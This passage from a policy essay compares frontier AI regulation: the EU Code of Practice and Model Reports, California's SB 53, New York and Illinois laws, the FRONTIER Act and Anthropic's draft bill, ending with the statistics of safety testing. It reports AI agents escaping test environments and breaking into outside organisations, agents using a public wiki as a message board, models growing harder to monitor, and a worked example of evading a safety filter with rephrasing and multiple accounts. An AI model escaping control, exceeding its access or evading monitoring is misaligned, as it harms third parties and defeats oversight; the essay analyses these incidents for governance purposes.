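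The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills this gap. Zacherl (2025), one of the independent experts who led the drafting, reproduces the final text in *Code of Practice*. The Code is voluntary and, as the Commission explains, creates no new obligations. Signing it gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission by some other adequate means that it complies.

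Each signatory writes a safety and security framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk. Under Measure 4.1, these criteria are normally tiers, or levels of danger defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. The signatory must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why this method keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what a model can do, the model may improve after testing, and users may get around the safeguards.

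Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must first reduce them to an acceptable level. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may also have to hold the model back, limit who can use it or withdraw it from sale.

The signatory gives its explanation in a Model Report, which under Measure 7.2 must include "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The signatory must also describe foreseeable conditions in which this justification would no longer hold, and say how it reached its decision and whether outsiders influenced it. With the test results, it must provide at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that readers can see some of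 what was scored.

The requirement to state the conditions for failure is probably the most useful. A company that has to name in advance what would prove it wrong finds it harder to dismiss that evidence when it appears. If one of the conditions occurs, Measure 7.6 requires an updated report. A serious incident or near miss can also trigger an update. Even without these triggers, the company must send an update for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

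A signatory must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version with the justification without delay. Officials may see the framework sooner, because the company must approve it at least two weeks before release and share it within five business days of approval. They could then have about a week before release to study the criteria, but no guaranteed time to check how the company applied them. Officials had longer under the American drug law of 1938, which allowed a drug to be sold if they did not object within sixty days.

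The Code therefore combines an explanation duty with elements of a safety case. As under an explanation duty, the provider sets the criteria, applies them and decides whether to release the model. But it must justify both the criteria and the decision to a regulator that can later test the model, order changes and impose fines. The Model Report resembles a safety case, except that nobody has to accept it before the model's release.

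### A model that reaches a tier

Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help criminals break into company networks. This comes under cyber offence, one of four risks for which the Code always requires tiers. The others are loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents.

The figures here are invented. The developer's framework puts a model in tier 2 if it can break into a simulated company network, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. A model is in tier 3 if it can do the same to a well-defended electricity grid. A tier 2 model may go on general sale only with a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks.

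In testing, the model succeeds in 16 of 40 attempts (40%), which is below the tier 2 limit. But with so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 55%, and criminals may find better instructions than the testers did. The developer's framework includes a safety margin for this and treats tier 2 as reached at 30%, so the model needs the filter.

The filter lets through 3 of every 100 test requests. An attacker can rephrase a blocked request, and if each attempt has an independent 3% chance, the probability that at least one of 50 gets through is

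1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

The developer therefore suspends any account after five blocked requests, which reduces the probability to 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Neither the Act nor the Code sets an acceptable probability, so the developer must decide whether 14% is low enough. It decides that it is, because even a successful request yields only part of an attack. It records this reasoning in the Model Report and states that evidence of attackers evading the suspensions would undermine it. It sends the report to the AI Office and releases the model the same day.

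Two months later, a researcher shows that one person can easily open ten accounts, which allows 50 attempts and brings the probability back to 78%. This meets the developer's own condition, so it must revise the report within a reasonable time. If it can no longer call the risk acceptable, it must also restrict the model or improve the safeguards. A good official reading the first report might have asked about multiple accounts, but could not have relied on getting an answer before the launch.

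A competitor with an equally capable model might define tier 2 as success in 80% of attempts and conclude that its model needs no filter. Behrens and Özcan found this kind of difference between companies before the Code existed. The Code doesn't forbid the higher limit, but the competitor has to justify it to an office that can compare the two frameworks. The public may be less able to compare them, because signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

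### The "similarly safe" exemption

The Code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, because a full assessment would waste effort if the model were a cheaper version of one the company had already examined. The signatory doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report or have independent outside evaluators test the model. It must still send the AI Office a report that explains why the exemption applies.

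To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must not foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way, or have any other reason to think it more dangerous. The company must also know the reference model well, and the Code assumes it does if it built that model.

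The reference model must normally have been through the full assessment, but a model that went on sale before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without one, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception is convenient for established companies, and it accepts the absence of known problems as a substitute for evidence. That is reasonable for a model that millions of people have used for a year, but less so for a dangerous ability that few of them would have tried to use.

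Small gains could also accumulate if a model that qualified by comparison could become the reference for the next one. Ten successive improvements of 2% would compound to about 22%. The Code does not explicitly allow or forbid this, but the AI Office has a good argument against it, because the Code requires a reference model to have completed the full assessment. A comparison of test scores can also miss a new feature that the tests do not measure, such as permission to act on a user's computer, so a sound comparison depends heavily on how honestly the company looks for other differences.

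If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped.

### Who has signed, and what the Commission can do

Most leading Western developers have signed the Code, but Meta has not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer was on that list. Article 55 applies to any provider of a model with systemic risk on the EU market, whether or not the provider has signed the Code.

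For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the Commission's powers under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), and it can evaluate a model itself or through others and demand the access needed to do so (Article 92). It can tell a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). It usually holds a structured dialogue first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,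 whichever is higher (Article 101).

Cornelißen points out that the Commission can fine a provider merely for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model. Companies that departed from the British governance code without explaining themselves faced no comparable penalty.

It is harder for the Commission to act against an honest but unconvincing explanation. It can require further safeguards under Article 93 only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, and it can fine a provider for breaking the Act only if it finds that the provider did so intentionally or negligently. The provider must produce a justification before release, but after release the Commission has to produce the evidence against it. A provider with a weak justification can therefore keep selling its model while the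 Commission gathers that evidence.

The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, Zacherl and the other experts who led work on the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. They had written the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. At that number, the evaluation unit would have two to seven staff per company, which is probably enough to read each company's reports carefully but not to repeat many of its tests. The experts also warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

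*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories object that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories include The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used and how its model performed in tests. Their objection is hard to answer, because in the example above, a reader who could not check the filter's 3% failure rate could not check the 14% either.

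### The first requests and the summer incidents

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

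Two incidents that summer led the Commission to ask more specific questions. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

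In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. Uuk says it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This matters for any Model Report that relies on monitoring to keep a risk acceptable, because the justification may no longer hold if monitoring works less well than it did when the company wrote the report.

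The Commission has also had trouble showing that it learns of incidents in time. Signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but its spokesman would not say when the report arrived. Cornelißen cites press reports that OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

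In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So far the AI Office has mainly used its new powers to get fuller explanations.

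If the Commission opens proceedings, it will have to show that the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes during testing. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

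The Code is broader, since signatories promise to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development. But the Code cannot extend the Act, so a promise about testing may be unenforceable if the exemption covers that testing. The exemption makes sense for ordinary research, where an unfinished product can hurt few people outside the laboratory, but less so for a model that can leave the laboratory by itself. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could use the AI Act to fine a company for misleading answers about a model on sale, but not for letting an unreleased model break into someone else's computers.

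## Disclosure and stopping powers in American AI law

The European Commission can order a company to withdraw an AI model, but must first gather serious evidence. No American statute written for frontier AI gives any official a comparable power. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers publish documents and report accidents. Members of Congress and Anthropic have proposed ways to stop a dangerous model, and the proposals differ most over who would have to persuade whom.

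### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), which is ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The statute is about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

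| What a large developer must provide | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risk | Reviewed at least once a year | The public |
| A transparency report, with summaries of risk assessments and their results | By the time a new model is released | The public |
| A summary of risks from using its models internally | Normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
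| A report of any critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or the police or another suitable authority in an emergency |

None of these provisions requires the residual risk to be acceptable. The framework must describe how the company sets its danger thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. A company could set a very lax threshold, describe it honestly and comply with the law. SB 53 also requires less explanation than the EU's Code of Practice, since the developer does not have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The closest thing to a general standard is the legislature's non-binding statement of intent, which includes the observation that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

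The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Releasing a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.01% of revenue, whereas the EU could fine the same company 3%, or $300 million.

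A company's duty to follow its own framework is the strongest part of the law, but the company can change that framework. It then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore relax a threshold and release a model the next day, weeks before explaining the change.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is not known to have hurt anyone, so the incident would have been reportable only on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The definition leaves out many near misses, which are valuable because they show what might go wrong before anyone is killed.

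*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and relies on public bodies to check it. The report calls the law a critical first step and adds that California will need better outside evaluation, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research.

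So far California relies more on trusting AI developers than on verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model. Gathering evidence before writing stricter rules is reasonable for a new technology, but the public bears the risk in the meantime.

### The abandoned test of unreasonable risk

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as its milder successor. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first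 violation, and 30% for later ones.

Even under SB 1047, the developer would have decided first whether the risk was reasonable, and the Attorney General would have had to show in court that it was not. But the dispute would have been about the danger itself, while under SB 53 it is about whether the company did what it said it would do.

Opponents said that nobody could know in advance what "unreasonable" meant for a technology with so little established practice. Supporters replied that negligence law requires reasonable care from everyone, including people who do new things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on other grounds, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone would use them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

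The objection about vagueness has probably weakened since then. Courts often judge reasonable care by comparing a company with its competitors, and SB 53 now requires those competitors to publish what they do.

New York made the same change within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with wording based on California's. The revision removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

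### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires outside audits. A developer covered by the Illinois law must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to be covered, although law firms generally describe Illinois as the first state to require any outside audit.

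Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard because developers offer the same models everywhere.

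An auditor can catch a company that promises a test and never runs it. This is an improvement on California's law, under which the Attorney General may have no way of finding out. But a compliance audit does not assess whether the promises were good enough. If the installer of the ropeless lift had published a limit of one fall a year, an auditor would have to report that a lift that fell once a year complied.

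### A federal test for acceptable risk

The main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would go further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026 with four colleagues. It would make large developers publish much the same documents as the states require and pay for an annual audit of their compliance. Developers would also have to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued.

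The bill is stricter on "very large" developers, which over three years have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether the developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

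The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares this to an independent crash test. The article discusses a June draft that would have had a federal centre set the acceptable level of risk, with advice from other agencies. In the July bill, Congress defines the level itself, and an Under Secretary of Commerce decides which verifiers have adequate methods for judging it.

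Regulators judge medicines by weighing benefits against risks, but here that test could permit a great deal of risk. Suppose that a verifier valued a prevented death at $9 million, as the NRC does, and that a model was worth $1 billion a year to its users. If the model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that killed 100,000 people, the expected harm would be 100 deaths a year, valued at $900 million. The benefits would be larger, so the model would pass. Counting economic damage would make the test stricter, but the definition sets no upper limit on risk like the British limit of tolerability. Many of the victims of an AI disaster might also never have used the model.

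The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. If a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, the verifier would lose its licence unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule would give the verifier good reason to be careful and place a burden of persuasion on it.

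The verifier would report at least every six months, and the bill does not tie these reports to releases. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* explains that in urgent cases the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could therefore act before convincing a court.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should have legal authority to "block or deter" the release of dangerous models. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, at companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic also said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong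 as Anthropic's framework.

In October, Politico obtained an unfinished draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), the draft was 37 pages long, with several penalties left blank and an empty section for findings. It did not mention Anthropic, but a company spokesperson told Politico that it represented Anthropic's framework.

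Under the draft, outside evaluators would assess the largest developers' models every 180 days. An evaluator that found a catastrophic risk would have to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). No federal agency could suspend the model. Commerce would have to ask a federal court in Washington, which could suspend it for an initial 45 days.

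Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Commerce would have to present its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. In the heptachlor and chlordane case, by contrast, the manufacturer had to persuade EPA, and the court largely deferred to the agency. The government would carry both burdens under Anthropic's draft. Its position would be much like FDA's when that agency tries to remove a dietary supplement from sale.

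The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the request, but a developer's lawyers could make good use of a list that includes only the harm of blocking the model.

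Hashim adds that the draft bill would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Although the bill is meant to create a power to stop models, Calvin concludes that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft bill's basic design in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the power to halt a model is substantial, that courts should guard against its abuse, and that the draft resembled how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces. He accepted that the bar for using the power must not be so high that nobody ever uses it, and said Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws.

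Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, answers that even in workplace law a judge can order a halt before the employer has heard about the case. The order can last up to five days, and then the employer can respond. He thinks AI law should allow at least this much, because some mistakes with AI could be permanent. He says the government already stops models first and argues later, as it did with Claude Fable 5, but that it does so without a proper procedure and badly damages America's reputation as a supplier.

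Cimino reasonably worries about abuse, since an official who can suspend a company's main product can also threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety. But a time limit protects against this almost as well as requiring the government to win in court first. An official might be allowed to stop a model for a week and then have to persuade a judge to extend the order. A week's delay in stopping a dangerous model could do far more harm than a false alarm, which would cost the developer a week of sales.

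In December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he had not read the draft. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said some congressional offices had asked for legislative language. He said his team had gone too far by writing a complete document and had made the section on overriding state laws too broad, and that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

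### Evaluators inside the company

The government needs evidence to persuade a judge, and the company that built a new model has most of the evidence about it. Mowshowitz notes that under the draft bill, an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the company, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and government power over the pace of development. Embedded evaluators would have much the same access as employees. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

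These evaluators could see experiments that never reach a published report, and might notice a problem months before release. They would help most with the burden of production, because someone independent could say what the company knew. They would help less with the burden of persuasion, because an alarmed evaluator would still need someone with the power to act. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share their assumptions.

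Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No law required either step, and the company is free to reverse them.

### One uncertain release under three laws

Suppose a large developer wants to know whether its new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. It asks 40 people with no training in biology to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills. Half may use the model and half only the internet. Nine of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with five of the 20 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one of every six such trials.

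The result is worrying but inconclusive. Suppose a careful official who has read all the evidence thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is unacceptably dangerous.

Under SB 53, the outcome depends on the company's framework. If the framework requires extra safeguards only after a statistically significant improvement, the model has not reached the threshold. The company publishes a summary of the trial and releases the model the same day. The Attorney General has no case, because the summary is accurate and the company did what it promised. If the framework instead treats any improvement as a warning, the company must apply the safeguards it promised or change the framework.

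Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to go to court. If it had to show that the model was more likely than not to be dangerous, a 30% chance that the model would give real help to terrorists would not be enough. Drawing on the Benzene case, Commerce could make the better argument that it only has to show a material *risk* of mass casualties, and that a 30% chance is plainly sufficient. A judge might accept this. The developer would reply that no known terrorist is using the model and that no harm is imminent, and would describe what hospitals and businesses would lose if the model were switched off.

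A licensing regime would keep a model off the market until its developer had persuaded an agency that it was safe. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for advanced AI in 2023. Under a "more likely than not" standard, a developer would still get a licence for a model with a 30% chance of being unsafe. The agency could refuse only under a stricter standard.

| | SB 53 | Anthropic's draft bill | Licensing |
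|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The model may be released | The model may be released | The model may not be released |
| Who must persuade whom? | The Attorney General must show a court that the company broke a disclosure rule or its own framework | Commerce must show a judge that the model is too dangerous | The developer must show an agency that the model is safe enough |
| Result if the standard is "more likely than not" | Released | Released, unless a 30% chance of danger is enough of a risk | Released |
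| Result if the standard is 95% | Released | Released, with the same exception | Not released without better evidence |

The laws would also affect a developer's incentive to run a larger trial, which could settle much of the doubt. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in 300 trials. A developer waiting for a licence would want to run that trial quickly, but a developer under SB 53 would have little reason to, because a significant result would push the model over the threshold.

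The FRONTIER Act would fall between these regimes. A verifier could record the small trial as a weakness and recommend a larger one, but the model could stay on sale in the meantime unless the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent risk.

In this example, licensing would make users wait for a model that is probably safe. An agency without enough experts might take months to read the results. A law could set a deadline and let the release go ahead if the agency missed it, but an overworked agency would then approve models by accident, as the FDA could under the 1938 drug law.

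### Weak evaluators and regulatory capture

Most of the federal proposals depend on outside evaluators, who are scarce. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, warns that evaluators who can certify themselves, as Anthropic's draft would allow, will compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The FRONTIER Act addresses this with licences and rules on conflicts of interest, and it forbids payments that depend on the result of the annual compliance audit. The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, but a verifier that missed a danger could lose its licence, which gives it a reason not to go easy on its client.

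A shortage of evaluators would delay releases in a licensing regime, but under the FRONTIER Act it would delay the safety duty instead. A very large developer has to hire a verifier only after the government has licensed one with room for new clients, and then usually has a year to do so. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin. This avoids punishing developers for a shortage they did not cause, but gives them little reason to help end it. In its framework, Anthropic suggests starting with lighter rules and tightening them as evaluators gain experience. Hashim objects that Commerce could never tighten the rules under the draft bill, because it would have no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model.

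Other critics see regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the phrase to Amodei's November plan. He has also warned that safety thresholds could hurt small companies and independent developers most, because they cannot spread the cost of compliance over billions in sales. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

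Anthropic's framework would exempt small companies through its limits on revenue and research spending, which answers much of this objection. A company that already pays an outside evaluator can still benefit if a growing rival has to start paying for one too. Safety advocates make the opposite accusation, that Anthropic wrote a bill so weak that it would mostly protect the company from the government. Both accusations fairly assume that a company will write rules in its own interest, but that assumption does not show whether the rules are too strict or too weak. The words "without deference" are better evidence on that question than who wrote them.

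Capture can also happen without any lobbying, because so few people understand the technology. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the California office that receives the companies' reports. The last move gives California an expert, but regulators will find it hard to recruit people who have never worked for the companies and don't hope to work for them.

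### The federal position in December 2026

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order pressured the states, partly by telling the Department of Commerce to withhold some broadband funding. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

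The administration has since relied on voluntary promises. Trump announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which TechSpot describes as "morally binding" and largely dependent on companies policing themselves. Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence also supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. A company that makes a voluntary promise does not have to persuade an official of anything, and the usual penalty for breaking the promise is embarrassment.

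Congress could override the state laws. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state rules on catastrophic risk but leave laws on matters such as child safety in place. The Institute for Law & AI called the June draft of the Obernolte and Trahan bill the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing its effect on state laws and strengthening federal powers. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, which would leave developers unable to get permission whatever evidence they presented.

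LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it has been since 23 July. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

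## How much testing can prove

To show that a product is safe, a developer usually points to tests in which nothing went wrong. A formula called the rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such tests. For the worst kinds of failure, this rate is often far above what anyone would accept.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a product fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent of each other. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The smaller this chance is for some value of *p*, the harder it is to believe in that value after a clean record. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

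(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost the same as −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than one time in 20. For each brake of the ropeless lift, 6,000 test stops without a failure give a bound of 1 in 2,000, which is the figure the installer claimed. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure would raise the 3 to about 4.7, even at 95% confidence.

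The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, since the true rate may be zero. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) warn in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* that if none of *n* patients suffers a certain harm, three of the next *n* quite possibly will.

If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none suffers a particular harm, the drug may still cause it in 1 person in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, it could harm 1,000 of them. ICH's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), an international guideline for drugs taken long-term for non-life-threatening conditions, uses the same reasoning. It asks for at least 100 patients to take the drug for a year, and says that if none has a serious side effect, the true yearly rate is probably no more than 3%. It also says trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect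 fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

Many medicines reach the market with less evidence than that. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted how many people had taken each of 498 new medicines before the EU approved it between 2011 and 2023. Applying the rule of three to their medians gives these bounds:

| Trials without the harm | The harm may still occur in |
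|---|---|
| 333 people (median for rare-disease medicines) | 1 in 110 |
| 1,787 people (median for other medicines) | 1 in 600 |
| 9,772 people (median for vaccines) | 1 in 3,300 |
| 3 billion flight hours | 1 in a billion hours |

The order makes some sense, because vaccines go to healthy people, while a patient with a rare disease may have no other treatment and there may be few patients to recruit. But the median for all new medicines has also fallen, from about 1,900 people in 2011 to generally below 900 since 2017. Regulators partly make up for this after approval: Bouwman and colleagues found that 82% of the medicines came with plans for extra safety monitoring. Early patients are therefore, in effect, part of a longer test.

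The rule works best for a harm that rarely happens without the drug. Heart attacks also happen without the drug, so a trial has to compare two groups, and detecting a small increase takes many more patients. Treating the bound as an estimate can also greatly overstate a risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators tell companies to use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that first appear after a drug goes on sale. If the trials had 1,500 participants, the company might list a side effect as affecting up to 1 in 500 patients when it affects 1 in 100,000.

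The last row of the table gives the aviation target for catastrophic failures, which goes back to Concorde. To support it by testing alone, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Fifty fleets of 1,000 aircraft would have to fly until retirement to reach that total.

### Two papers from 1993

Two papers from 1993 explained why the usual ways around this problem don't work for software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With ten copies running side by side, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average. With 10,000 copies, it would still take 114 years.

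Developers fix bugs as they find them, and Butler and Finelli used the resulting rate of improvement to predict how long six programs would take to become highly reliable. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug would be rarer than the one before, and finding the last would take more than 300,000 years. For the other five programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

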